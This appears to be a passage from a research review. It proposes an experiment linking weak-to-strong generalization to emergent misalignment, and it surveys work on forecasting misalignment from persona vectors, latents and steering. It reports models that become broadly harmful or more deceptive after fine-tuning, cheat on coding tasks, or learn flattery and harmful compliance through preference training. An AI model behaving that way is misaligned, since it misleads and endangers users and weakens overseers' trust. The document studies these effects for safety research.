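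Both arms should train for the same number of steps, but no single stopping point is neutral between them. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. On their language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher at the best stopping point, as judged by the correct answers, than at the end of training. More training on weak labels can thus push a model towards the narrow solution, while more training on harmful answers may well strengthen the broad one. The experimenter should therefore save every model at the same few points, choose one in advance for the main comparison, and report the rest. Picking the best point for the weak-label arm alone would inflate its result.

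Finally, all arms should start from the same model. A chat model is the natural choice because its misaligned-answer rate starts low. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that misalignment in a safety-trained model may be hard to separate from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new. The arm trained on correct answers controls for some of this, but harmful answers might cause more forgetting than correct ones do, so the experiment would be worth repeating on a few models without chat training.

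### Every measurement on every arm

The experimenter would take every measurement on every training set before any fine-tuning, including persona latents on the weak labels and truth probes on the harmful answers. *Knowingly Wrong* comes closest, since it applies both persona vectors and truth probes to its wrong answers, but it has no weak supervisor.

The shared pool makes the extra measurements cheap. Let $m(x, y)$ be any reading of the untouched model on answer $y$ to question $x$, such as a truth probe's score or the projection onto a persona vector. If arm $a$ uses answer $y_n^a$ to question $n$, its score is:

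$$M_a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ m(x_n, y_n^a) - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \neq y_n^a} m(x_n, y) \right]$$

The inner sum covers the other two answers to the same question, which serve as the reference. The model only has to process each answer once to score every arm that uses the pool. Suppose a truth probe gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong one a score of 0. The correct arm then scores 1, the harmful arm −0.5, and a weak-label arm with 64% correct answers 0.46. The random-error arm would also score 0.46. With a real probe, the weak labels might score higher than the random errors, which would mean the supervisor's mistakes fall on questions where the strong model also separates right from wrong less clearly.

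Measurements after training need the same controls. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, to prefer harmful advice. In one of these models, the angle between the activations for harmful and sound answers shrank from 27.6° to 3.5°. The angle also shrank to about 4° in a control model that had only learned to prefer the politer of two sound answers. The control still preferred sound advice to harmful advice in about 90% of pairs, so the smaller angle is not specific to misalignment.

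Each trained model then takes both outcome tests. Accuracy is the share of held-out medical questions on which it gives the correct answer the highest probability per token, the same rule the weak supervisor follows. A judge should also check the model's written answers, because *Knowingly Wrong* found that models trained on wrong answers may write them while still preferring the true ones in multiple choice. For the harmful arm, low accuracy on medical questions would show little more than that the training worked, so all models should also answer questions from a second subject, such as chemistry or history. If the harmful arm becomes less accurate there too, training has weakened more than its medical answers.

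The misaligned-answer rate comes from questions outside medicine, and the experimenter has to decide which questions qualify before seeing any results. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which induces misalignment through examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, removed every test question close to finance, physical risk, medical safety, illegality or acute vulnerability, without looking at the models' answers. Only 35 of the 64 questions remained. The paper also sorted related questions into 16 families, so that several wordings of one question would not count several times.

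The test questions should also cover different tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more strongly to questions with the same task as the training data than to questions on the same subject. A test with only requests for advice would therefore make the misalignment look broader than it is. Their broad test has 240 questions on 29 subjects, divided evenly among four tasks.

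Because every arm trains on written answers, the judge can score the weak-label models for misalignment too.

### Broad and narrow solutions

The two outcomes can share a scale only if the broad and narrow solutions on one side correspond to those on the other. The proposed mapping is:

| | Weak labels | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad solution | Give the true answer | Be a malicious or reckless adviser in general |
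| Narrow solution | Give the answer the supervisor would pick | Give harmful answers to medical questions only |
| Where the two differ | Questions the supervisor gets wrong | Questions outside medicine |
| Expected score of a narrow learner | The supervisor's accuracy | The correct arm's misaligned-answer rate |
| Estimated score of a broad learner | The correct arm's accuracy | The broadly harmful arm's misaligned-answer rate |

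The main flaw in this mapping is that the true concept contradicts some of the weak labels, whereas a bad character fits all the harmful answers. Suppose the supervisor is right on 64% of the questions and its mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong answers. Counting only the choice among the three answers, a model that guesses at random has an average loss of 1.58 bits per question. A model that relies only on the truth, and allows for the right rate of errors, can reach 1.30 bits. A perfect copy of the supervisor would reach 0, so relying on the truth achieves less than a fifth of the possible reduction in loss. In the harmful arm, both the general bad character and the medical-only one can reach 0. If salience predicted misalignment well and PGR badly, this difference in fit might be the whole reason.

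A sixth arm, called weakly harmful, would remove most of the difference. The experimenter trains another small supervisor to pick the harmful answer, stops when it does so on 64% of new questions, and then trains the strong model on its picks. A bad character now fits the labels as well as the truth fits the original weak labels, and the supervisor's errors again have a pattern that the strong model could imitate. Wang and colleagues' results with partly wrong answers suggest that this arm would still produce some misalignment. Comparing it with the weak-label arm gives the fairest test of whether salience works the same way on both sides, and comparing it with the harmful arm shows how much the misfit matters.

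With six arms, eight strong models and three training runs per combination, the experiment would take 144 fine-tuning runs. That seems feasible, since Chen and colleagues' benchmark covers 16 failure modes and over 5,000 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode, which implies more than 300 fine-tuned models.

The two measures also don't quite match, because PGR compares the solutions on medical questions and the misaligned-answer rate compares them on questions outside medicine. Testing the models trained on weak labels on the second subject helps, because it shows whether they have become more accurate in general or only on medical questions.

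The experimenter can check the mapping with models known to have learned the narrow solution. Burns and colleagues produced such models by adding to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the model's own. This made copying the supervisor trivial, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. On the harmful side, the extra penalty in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* can keep the bad answers within one domain. Both kinds of model should score close to 0 on the common scale. If the penalized model scores 0.2, either the penalty failed or the scale's zero is in the wrong place.

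However, a model can score low without having learned the narrow solution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a strong model's gain over its supervisor is at most on the order of the square root of their disagreement. A model that imitates its supervisor perfectly therefore gains nothing, but a model that makes its own mistakes could also show no gain. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can count how often the strong model repeats the supervisor's wrong answers instead of picking the other one.

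The equivalent check on the harmful side is whether the model gives harmful answers to new medical questions. If it doesn't, a low rate of harmful answers in other domains only means that training failed. In experiments with artificial data, Askin and colleagues accounted for this by dividing the misalignment in other domains by the misalignment in the training domain. After this adjustment, tasks the model had learned well beforehand still spread misalignment further, but the trend was weaker.

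### One scale for both outcomes

With these reference points, the PGR formula works on both sides:

$$G = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{narrow learner}}{\text{broad learner} - \text{narrow learner}}$$

$G$ is the share of the gap to a reference model that training closes. To take an invented example, suppose that the weak supervisor has an accuracy of 64%, the weak-label arm 76%, and the correct arm 84%. Suppose also that the misaligned-answer rate is 2% in the correct arm, 20% in the harmful arm, and 62% in the broadly harmful arm. Then:

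$$G_{\text{weak}} = \frac{76 - 64}{84 - 64} = 0.60 \qquad G_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{20 - 2}{62 - 2} = 0.30$$

Training on weak labels has closed 60% of its gap, and training on harmful answers 30%.

The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one strong model had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, which became a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty grew almost fivefold because the gap was only about 21 points. With a gap of 5 points, the same uncertainty in accuracy would make the PGR uncertain by ±0.18, even if both reference scores were exact. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling. The harmful side could have a similar problem if a model resists even broadly harmful training. If its rate of misaligned answers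 rose only from 2% to 5%, one extra misaligned answer in every hundred would change $G$ by a third.

The experimenter could set a minimum gap in advance, perhaps 10 points, and report models below it separately. Leaving them out would be risky, because they might share a trait, such as being small, that also affects salience.

The ratio also depends on the choice of reference model. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* uses the same kind of ratio, but its ceiling is the strong model after reinforcement learning. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio, which compares the weakly supervised model with a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels. PGR has a standard ceiling, but emergent misalignment has none. If the reference in the example gave misaligned answers 90% of the time, perhaps because its prompt told it to be evil, the harmful arm's $G$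 would fall from 0.30 to 0.20 with no change in the arm itself. The raw percentages should therefore always accompany the ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mainly reports accuracy instead of PGR, because differences in PGR between its weak models were not informative.

Even with good reference models and large gaps, we can't conclude from 0.60 and 0.30 that weak-to-strong generalization went twice as far, because both ratios depend on the scale. Going from 2% to 20% multiplies the misaligned-answer rate by ten, but it is a small step towards 62% in percentage points. If we convert every percentage $p$ to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{100-p}$, before computing the ratios, the same invented results give 0.53 for weak labels and 0.57 for harmful answers. The order reverses, and the two are nearly equal. Neither scale is obviously right, so the experimenter has to choose one before seeing the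 results.

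## Do measurements on the untouched model forecast weak-to-strong gains?

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) come closest to a forecast in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They compare the weak and strong models' activations before fine-tuning, without using task labels, and find that the result tracks how many mistakes the strong model makes after learning from the weak one. But each experiment varies the weak model and keeps the strong model fixed, so the results can't show whether strong models in which truth is more salient gain more, as the shared hypothesis predicts.

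### What the strong model represents and the weak one misses

The theory treats fine-tuning as training a linear function on fixed activations. Suppose there are $n$ training questions. For each pair of questions, we take the inner product of the model's activations, which is large when the model represents the two similarly, and collect the results in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. Then we compute

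$$P = \frac{K}{n}\left(\frac{K}{n} + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is the strength of regularization, meaning anything in training that discourages the model from relying on faint features. If we multiply $P$ by a list of $n$ labels, we get the part of that list that a linear function of the activations can reproduce. Patterns that the model represents strongly survive almost intact, and faint ones shrink. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a pattern with strength 1 in $K/n$ keeps 91% of its size, while one with strength 0.01 keeps 9%.

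Let $P_w$ be this matrix for the weak model and $P_s$ the one for the strong model. Then $(I - P_w)$ picks out what the weak model can't reproduce, and $P_s(I - P_w)$ picks out the part of this remainder that the strong model represents well. Xue and colleagues compute both matrices from the "principal" part of the activations, which is the part that a sample of this size captures reliably. In practice, they keep the directions or coordinates with the largest variance.

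Their main theorem concerns the gap between two copies of the strong model, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct ones. If $y$ is the list of correct labels, the average squared difference between the two copies' predictions on new questions is approximately

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left\lVert P_s(I - P_w)\,y \right\rVert^2$$

The strong model falls short of its ceiling to the extent that the correct labels contain something it represents well but its supervisor doesn't.

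This formula needs the correct labels. To avoid needing them, Xue and colleagues use the operator norm $\lVert P_s(I - P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}}$, the largest factor by which the matrix can scale any list of labels. A value of 0 means the weak model covers everything the strong one represents, while a value near 1 means there is at least one pattern the strong model represents almost fully and the weak one misses. The squared norm times the average squared label is an upper bound on the gap. But the bound describes the worst case over all possible tasks, and the worst pattern may have nothing to do with truth.

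### Which errors the student copies

A toy example from the same paper illustrates the theory. Each item has a true value $y$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has one strong feature, equal to $y$. The weak model's strong feature is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where the noise $\zeta$ is independent of $y$ and has the same distribution. Both models also have a huge number of faint random features that carry no information about $y$.

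After training on correct labels, the weak model predicts $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. It underestimates the size of $y$ by 40%, which contributes 0.16 to the average squared error, and it adds noise, which contributes 0.24, for a total of 0.40.

The strong model then learns from these predictions. It matches the $0.6y$ with its strong feature, so it copies the underestimate. The strong feature contains no $\zeta$, but the model can still fit the noise in the training labels with its faint features. There are so many of these that each training item has an almost unique combination of them, and the model can adjust its answer to one item with little effect on the others. So it reproduces the weak labels almost perfectly in training. A new item's combination of faint features is unrelated to those in the training set, so the adjustments nearly cancel out and the model predicts about $0.6y$, for an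 error of 0.16.

Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits the errors in its training data almost exactly but still does well on new data. A training loss near zero in the matched experiment would therefore not prove that the strong model had learned to imitate its supervisor, so the experimenter has to test the model on new questions.

The ceiling error in this example is about 0, so the strong model recovers (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.40 = 60% of the gap in squared error. If we score only whether each prediction has the right sign, the weak model is wrong on about 22% of items and the strong model on almost none, so the PGR is nearly 100%.

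A small change to the example shows why a truth probe might fail to forecast gains. Suppose the strong model has a second strong feature, equal to $\zeta$. A linear probe trained on correct labels would still predict $y$ perfectly. But the strong model can now express the supervisor's whole error through its strong features, so it copies all of that error and gains nothing. The probe scores perfectly on both strong models, although the original recovers 60% of the gap and the modified one recovers 0%. The operator norm does differ between them, at 0.63 for the original and 1 for the modified model.

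In this theory, for the strong model to gain, truth must be salient and the supervisor's errors must be hard for the model to represent. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that a student gains more when its supervisor's errors are random than when it can easily copy them.

### Three experiments

Xue and colleagues tested the label-free measure by fixing one strong model in each experiment, training it on labels from many weak models in turn, and comparing its error with the norm for each weak-strong pair.

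| Strong model | Supervisors | Tasks | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | A linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgments | A linear layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions (SciQ), product reviews, reading comprehension | The whole model |

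The researchers report a strong rank correlation between the norm and the strong model's error on all eight datasets. The third experiment matters most here because it follows Burns and colleagues' recipe of updating every weight, a case the theory doesn't cover. The activations change during this training, so the researchers used those of the pre-trained models, normalized layer by layer. They call this a simple heuristic, and it's somewhat surprising that it works.

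To compute $P$, the researchers had to set a cut-off for what counts as principal and a value for $\beta$. They used the same constants for every weak model in an experiment, so they couldn't tune them to individual supervisors. In the first experiment, they set every constant to 0.1. In the third, they tried 98 combinations for each dataset and reported the best, which means they used the outcomes to choose the measure. They also tried last-layer activations there and got worse results. A forecaster couldn't make either comparison, because the outcomes wouldn't be known yet.

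The range of results across the 98 combinations is more useful than the best one, because a forecaster would have to pick a setting in advance. The lowest correlation was still around 0.6, so any of these settings would have done about that well or better. With 28 supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, even if we treat the supervisors as independent. They aren't fully independent, since seven belong to the LaMini family. The 150 small transformers are even less independent, because they come in only three sizes, each pre-trained for between 1 and 50 passes. In the second experiment, most settings gave a clear positive correlation, but some gave lower ones.

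The norm captures information that model size does not. Some of the smallest molecular models were better supervisors than some models twice as wide, probably because they had trained for longer, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller language models in the third experiment, the norm still predicted the strong model's error well, but the number of activations did not. Size varies less among these smaller models, which makes it harder to predict error from size, but the norm was tested on the same restricted group.

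The supervisor's own accuracy would have been a harder baseline. Better supervisors generally produce better students, and $(I - P_w)$ also picks out less when the supervisor is better. The norm could therefore correlate with the strong model's error mostly because it reflects how good the supervisor is. The published comparisons don't rule this out, because their baselines are size and the dimension of the principal part.

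Another limitation is that Xue and colleagues forecast the strong model's error, while we need a forecast of its PGR. In Lang and colleagues' SciQ experiment, a better supervisor nearly halved the strong model's error but left its PGR almost the same. A measure could forecast that drop in error perfectly and still not predict what share of the gap a model will recover.

### Probing for truth before and after training

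Burns and colleagues had already used linear probes to study salience in 2023. They probed only the model's final activations and averaged the results over a subset of their language tasks. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72%, and one trained on weak labels did worse. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%, so for most of these tasks, a linear function of the final activations doesn't capture everything the model can do.

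They also fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on the correct labels. The probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%, and was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's flawed labels had apparently made the correct labels easier to read from the activations, even where the model's output still followed the supervisor.

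This is good evidence that something like elicitation happens during weak-to-strong training, but it isn't a forecast, because the rise from 72% to 78% appears only after fine-tuning on weak labels, when we could measure the model's accuracy directly. It also doesn't show that the content of the weak labels caused the rise, because the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on, for example, shuffled labels for the same questions. That training might also have raised the figure, though probably by less.

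The 72% average probe accuracy comes from the untouched model, so in principle it could help forecast weak-to-strong gains. To test this, Burns and colleagues would have had to report probe accuracy for each task or model and compare it with PGR. A single average can't show whether the two are correlated.

Prompting is another way to measure the untouched model. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues gave models either the question alone or five solved examples followed by the question. Most of the models did poorly, but with five examples the largest ones came close to fine-tuned performance on many tasks. PGR on the language tasks also rises with the size of the strong model, which fits the idea that larger models gain more because their knowledge is easier to bring out. But many other things rise with size too. A better test would compare models of the same size to see whether the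 ones that respond best to prompting also recover more of the gap.

### Disagreement with the supervisor

A rather different predictor is the misfit, which is how far the trained strong model's answers differ from its supervisor's. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{strong model's error} \leq \text{weak model's error} - \text{misfit}$$

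where all three are average squared differences on new data.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of answers is a point in space, and the sets that the strong model can learn to give form a region. The weak labels are usually a point outside that region, and training moves the strong model to the point in the region closest to them. If the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the truth lies inside it, then the lines from the trained strong model to the truth and to the weak labels meet at an angle of at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the strong model to each of them.

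The toy example fits this exactly. On new items, the strong model predicts $0.6y$ and the weak model predicts $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, so the misfit is 0.24. Subtracting this from the weak model's error of 0.40 leaves 0.16, which is the strong model's error.

The paper also applies the result to real molecules, using eight weak models as supervisors and ranking the strong models by the weak model's error minus the misfit. On a dataset about lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats), this ranking nearly matched the ranking by true error, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and put the best strong model first. The true errors were between 0.04 and 0.17 higher than the simple inequality allows. This is consistent with a second version of the theorem, which adds terms for the strong model's inability to represent these properties perfectly and for its limited training sample.

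But misfit can't serve as a forecast here, because computing it requires a strong model already trained on the weak labels. The ranking also requires the weak model's true error. The theorem covers regression with squared loss, and the paper explicitly excludes classification.

Even after training, we can't tell from the misfit alone whether the strong model has gained. The same paper reverses the roles in its simulations, so that the model with the worse representation learns from the one with the better representation. Disagreement with the supervisor then corresponds to a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. This also happened without deliberate reversal when both models had little pre-training data, because the two-layer network learned a better representation than the eight-layer one. So we can interpret the misfit only if we already know which model represents the task better, and we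 would have to learn that from a salience measurement.

### A theory in which training sharpens the concept

Xue and colleagues' theory assumes the activations stay fixed, so it can't explain why fine-tuning on weak labels made truth easier to read. Awano and Suzuki study the case where training can change the features.

They assume that the quality of an answer is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on a single direction in the $d$-dimensional input space. Pre-training has given the strong model approximate information about each direction. For the task of interest, it has narrowed the direction to an $s$-dimensional subspace. The weak model has learned that direction almost exactly. The strong model chooses the training questions, nearly all of which lie in the $s$-dimensional subspace.

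The main theorem is that, under these assumptions, a substantial share of the strong model's neurons for the task will turn towards the right direction in about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $s$ is the dimension of the subspace, not of the full space. If pre-training has narrowed the search from 1,024 dimensions to 128, training therefore needs about 23 times fewer steps. In a simulation with these dimensions, neurons that started with a cosine similarity of at least 0.09 to the right direction and met a sign condition ended at about 0.95.

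This gives "salience" the definition it needs, by which a concept is more salient if pre-training has confined it to a smaller subspace. However, the theorem doesn't show that the strong model becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the task, and the supervisor's errors limit the alignment that the theorem guarantees. When Awano and Suzuki say that the strong model surpasses the weak one, they mean that it learns the task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the weak model never had. That's a different result from a positive PGR. The analysis also covers only the first of the network's two layers, and requires the task's contribution to be symmetric, so that moving in either direction from zero has the same effect.

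Awano and Suzuki don't derive any predictions about probes, but their theory suggests some. If the strong model encodes the subspace but not the direction, a probe trained on enough correct labels should find the direction, and it should need fewer labels when the subspace is smaller. This is another reason to forecast with the number of labels a probe needs instead of its final accuracy. After the strong model is trained on weak labels, a probe on it should need fewer correct labels than before. The rise in probe accuracy from 72% to 78% in Burns and colleagues' work is broadly consistent with this, although they didn't measure the number of labels needed.

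A low probe score also means different things under the two theories. If activations are fixed, it limits how well the strong model can do. If training can sharpen features, a model with a mediocre score could still improve a lot, as long as pre-training has put the concept in a small enough subspace. The ten-point gap between probing and full fine-tuning on correct labels favours the second theory, at least for the final activations of those models.

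### From varying the supervisor to varying the strong model

Of the three salience measurements, only the truth probe is closely related to a quantity that these studies tested as a forecast, Xue and colleagues' $P_s(I - P_w)$. Multiplying $P_s$ by the correct labels gives the answers of a regularized linear truth probe on its own training questions, so the labelled version of the formula combines a truth probe on the strong model with a measure of what the supervisor lacks. But they tested the version without labels, which isn't specific to truth. None of these studies compares a truth probe's accuracy with PGR across strong models, or tests the other two measurements, the projection of the weak labels onto a truth direction and the effect of steering along it.

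The matched experiment could fill part of this gap cheaply, because its question pool comes with correct answers. When regularization is small and the activations are well behaved, the strong model's error is roughly its ceiling error plus the gap in the theorem. In terms of squared error, this gives

$$\text{PGR} \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert P_s(I - P_w)\,y\rVert^2 / n}{\text{weak error} - \text{ceiling error}}$$

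For the toy example, this is 1 − 0.16 / 0.40, or 60%, as before. The experimenter can estimate both errors on the right-hand side with probes on the two untouched models to forecast PGR before any fine-tuning. The predicted values will probably be inaccurate, because full fine-tuning goes beyond what a probe can read, but they might still rank the strong models correctly.

This test should keep the supervisor the same and vary the strong model, with the tuning constants fixed in advance on other tasks. The natural baselines would be a truth probe alone and the size of the strong model. The weakly harmful arm also has a supervisor, so the same calculation applies there, with labels for which answer is harmful instead of which is correct. The result would forecast how well the strong model learns to pick harmful medical answers from a supervisor that often fails to pick them. It wouldn't forecast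 whether the harm spreads to questions outside medicine, because $K$ contains only the medical questions.

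## Do persona measurements forecast emergent misalignment?

Persona measurements taken before fine-tuning give some indication of its effects. They rise with how wrong the training answers are, and training on documents that strongly activate a misaligned latent does more harm than training on random documents. But many of the most impressive results come from models that researchers had already fine-tuned, and others depend on a latent or setting chosen after the outcomes were known. Most also compare datasets within one model, while the shared hypothesis requires forecasting which models will generalize further from the same data.

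### Persona vectors before and after training

A natural way to forecast emergent misalignment is to project a training set onto a persona vector and expect more misalignment from sets that lie further towards evil or dishonesty. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) as a way to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, they also found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model shows the trait. Only the projection of the data can serve as a forecast, because measuring the shift requires the fine-tuned model, and by then an experimenter could ask it questions and count the misaligned answers.

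*Knowingly Wrong* used eight persona vectors to measure both the training data before fine-tuning and the shift in the model afterward. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on sets of wrong answers at five levels, from nearly right to absurd, in each of four subjects (mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports). When the original and fine-tuned models' activations were compared on 50 neutral questions, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism had shifted most, and they shifted further when the training answers were more wrong. The same three traits also rose with wrongness in every subject when the training sets were run through the original model. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% across the levels, so ranking the sets by their projections onto these vectors before training would have put them roughly in order of misalignment.

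This is a forecast, but an easy one, because GPT-4.1-mini had already sorted the answers by wrongness and anyone could have got a similar ranking by reading them. Persona vectors would be more useful if they could also rank datasets that are equally wrong, but they failed to do so for pairs that taught the same false fact in different ways.

### Reading the toxic persona latent

When Wang and colleagues write that the toxic persona latent can "predict" whether a model will be emergently misaligned, they mostly mean that it can identify models that already are. They selected the latent by comparing GPT-4o's activations on the 44 test questions with those of nine models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers. The increase in the latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across their training domains, and its activation on a single question was enough to separate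 them.

Their experiment with mixed data comes closer to an early warning. They kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice, but not until 75% for code. In both domains, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active at 5% wrong answers, when the misaligned-answer rate was still zero.

A developer who saw that rise would have good reason to check the data. But the latent rose at 5% in both subjects, while misalignment set in at very different shares, so the developer couldn't tell from a rise alone how close the model was to misbehaving. It's also unclear whether the models at 5% had changed in ways the 44 questions missed or the rise was a false alarm. One result favours the first explanation. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also showed a rise in the latent and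 scored 0% on the 44 questions, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

All of these readings come after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also repeated their ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But this ranking also compares the original model with the fine-tuned one, so it isn't a forecast either.

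The persona explanation of emergent misalignment suggests a forecast that needs only the original model. If a bad persona makes the wrong answers more probable, steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona should lower its loss on those answers, and the size of the drop might track the later misaligned-answer rate. The mixtures would test this better than the full advice datasets, which all caused about the same amount of misalignment, because the rates for the mixtures start at zero and climb.

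Forecasting from a single latent may also miss some misalignment. Training on obviously wrong answers tended to raise latents for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong ones raised a latent for understatement. Models trained on the subtly wrong answers were slightly more misaligned but less likely to recommend illegal acts, the behaviour that the toxic persona latent promotes.

### Steering and misalignment in four open models

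Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions. Between 16.67% and 35.00% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% for copies trained on harmless advice. They also steered the aligned models with one latent at a time and recorded the largest effect each had within their 10% limit on incoherent answers.

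They don't ask whether steering forecasts the effect of fine-tuning across models, but their figures allow a rough check:

| Model | Best single latent, steering | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

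For medical advice, the two orders match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. For legal and security advice, the rank correlations are only 0.4 and about 0.2, because Gemma 2 was the second easiest to steer but the least misaligned after training. With 240 answers per model, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so several of these differences could be noise. The researchers also picked the best latent by its effect in the same kind of test. This evidence is weak, but it comes from the comparison needed to test the salience hypothesis, which keeps the training data fixed and varies the model.

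### From web documents to misalignment

Vetter and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what kind of text the latents come from. The models' pre-training data is not public, so they used a million web documents as a stand-in and measured how active each of 23 misalignment-causing latents was on each document. The documents that most activated these latents featured villains, domination and coercive control, or had a mocking tone. This analysis does not identify which fine-tuning examples caused a model's misalignment.

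However, one follow-up experiment works much like a forecast. For each latent, the researchers fine-tuned the corresponding model on the 1,000 documents where that latent was most active. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of those it was among the 200 latents whose activity rose most. So a latent's activity on a text predicts fairly well whether training on that text will make the latent more active.

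It was a much worse guide to misalignment. For three of the latents, the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers while keeping the human authors' content and tone. Training on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the run that reached 4.6% also produced 32% incoherent answers. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers using the documents only as inspiration. These produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% with random documents. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with the selected documents (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

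Both the content that activates these latents and the form of that content therefore matter, but a latent's activity on the source text doesn't account for the form. A forecast based on this activity would have been wrong about the human-written documents. Activity scores are probably only comparable between training sets with the same format and type of author, as in the matched experiment.

### Simulating the effect of training

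Another approach avoids choosing a persona at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the training data through the untouched model and average the activations at the last token of each example. Call this average $\bar{h}_l$ at layer $l$. They then add a multiple of it at every layer while the model answers test questions:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha\,\bar{h}_l$$

The forecast is how often the model shows the behaviour under this intervention. The method in effect steers the model with the dataset itself, and takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

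They tried it on datasets that look unrelated to a subject, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, but that make a model name that subject as its favourite after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B named the panda 13.4% of the time. The forecast was a rise to 25.8%, and the actual rate was 30.0%. For Reagan, the forecast was a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York City, the forecast was a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.4%.

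The forecasts are hard to judge because the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. They tested two harmless instruction datasets. Fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 41.9% with the dataset that discussed safety, and to 44.9% with the one that didn't. The reported forecasts, which used $\alpha = 2$, were 47.3% and 52.1%. With $\alpha = 1$ they would have been 43.3% and 46.9%, and with $\alpha = 3$ only 0.5% and 1.1%, because the model's output broke down. The forecast was higher for the dataset without safety topics at every positive value shown, as was the actual rate after fine-tuning, so the method may rank datasets better than it predicts rates.

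The same study includes insecure code, the training data in which emergent misalignment was first found, but the result is uninformative because insecure code caused no more harm than secure code, leaving no extra harm to forecast. Qwen3-14B gave 45.4% unsafe answers after fine-tuning on insecure code and 47.9% after secure code. The forecasts were also nearly equal, at 44.9% and 45.1%.

*Where do LLM values come from* points out that the method requires knowing which behaviour to test for. This is a serious limitation for a developer looking for unexpected behaviours, but a smaller one for the matched experiment, whose test questions are fixed in advance.

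### A forecast for preference training

The highest published figure comes from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of training. In preference training, each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the preferred kind. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to find concepts that are significantly more active in one group of responses than in the other. This is the same comparison as the one between harmful and harmless answers to the same questions.

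They also give a reason why such a comparison should forecast the outcome. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, the ideal result of training on a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If the reward is a sum of contributions from independent concepts, each concept gets its own multiplier. For example, if preferred responses tend to be both helpful and flattering, training will push up flattery as well as helpfulness, whether or not anyone wanted that.

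*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of this work, reports that the forecasts accounted for 90% of the variance in what models learned ($R^2$ = 0.9). Training on the main dataset, Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs, made models more willing to comply with certain harmful requests. The researchers traced much of this to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a request framed as fiction.

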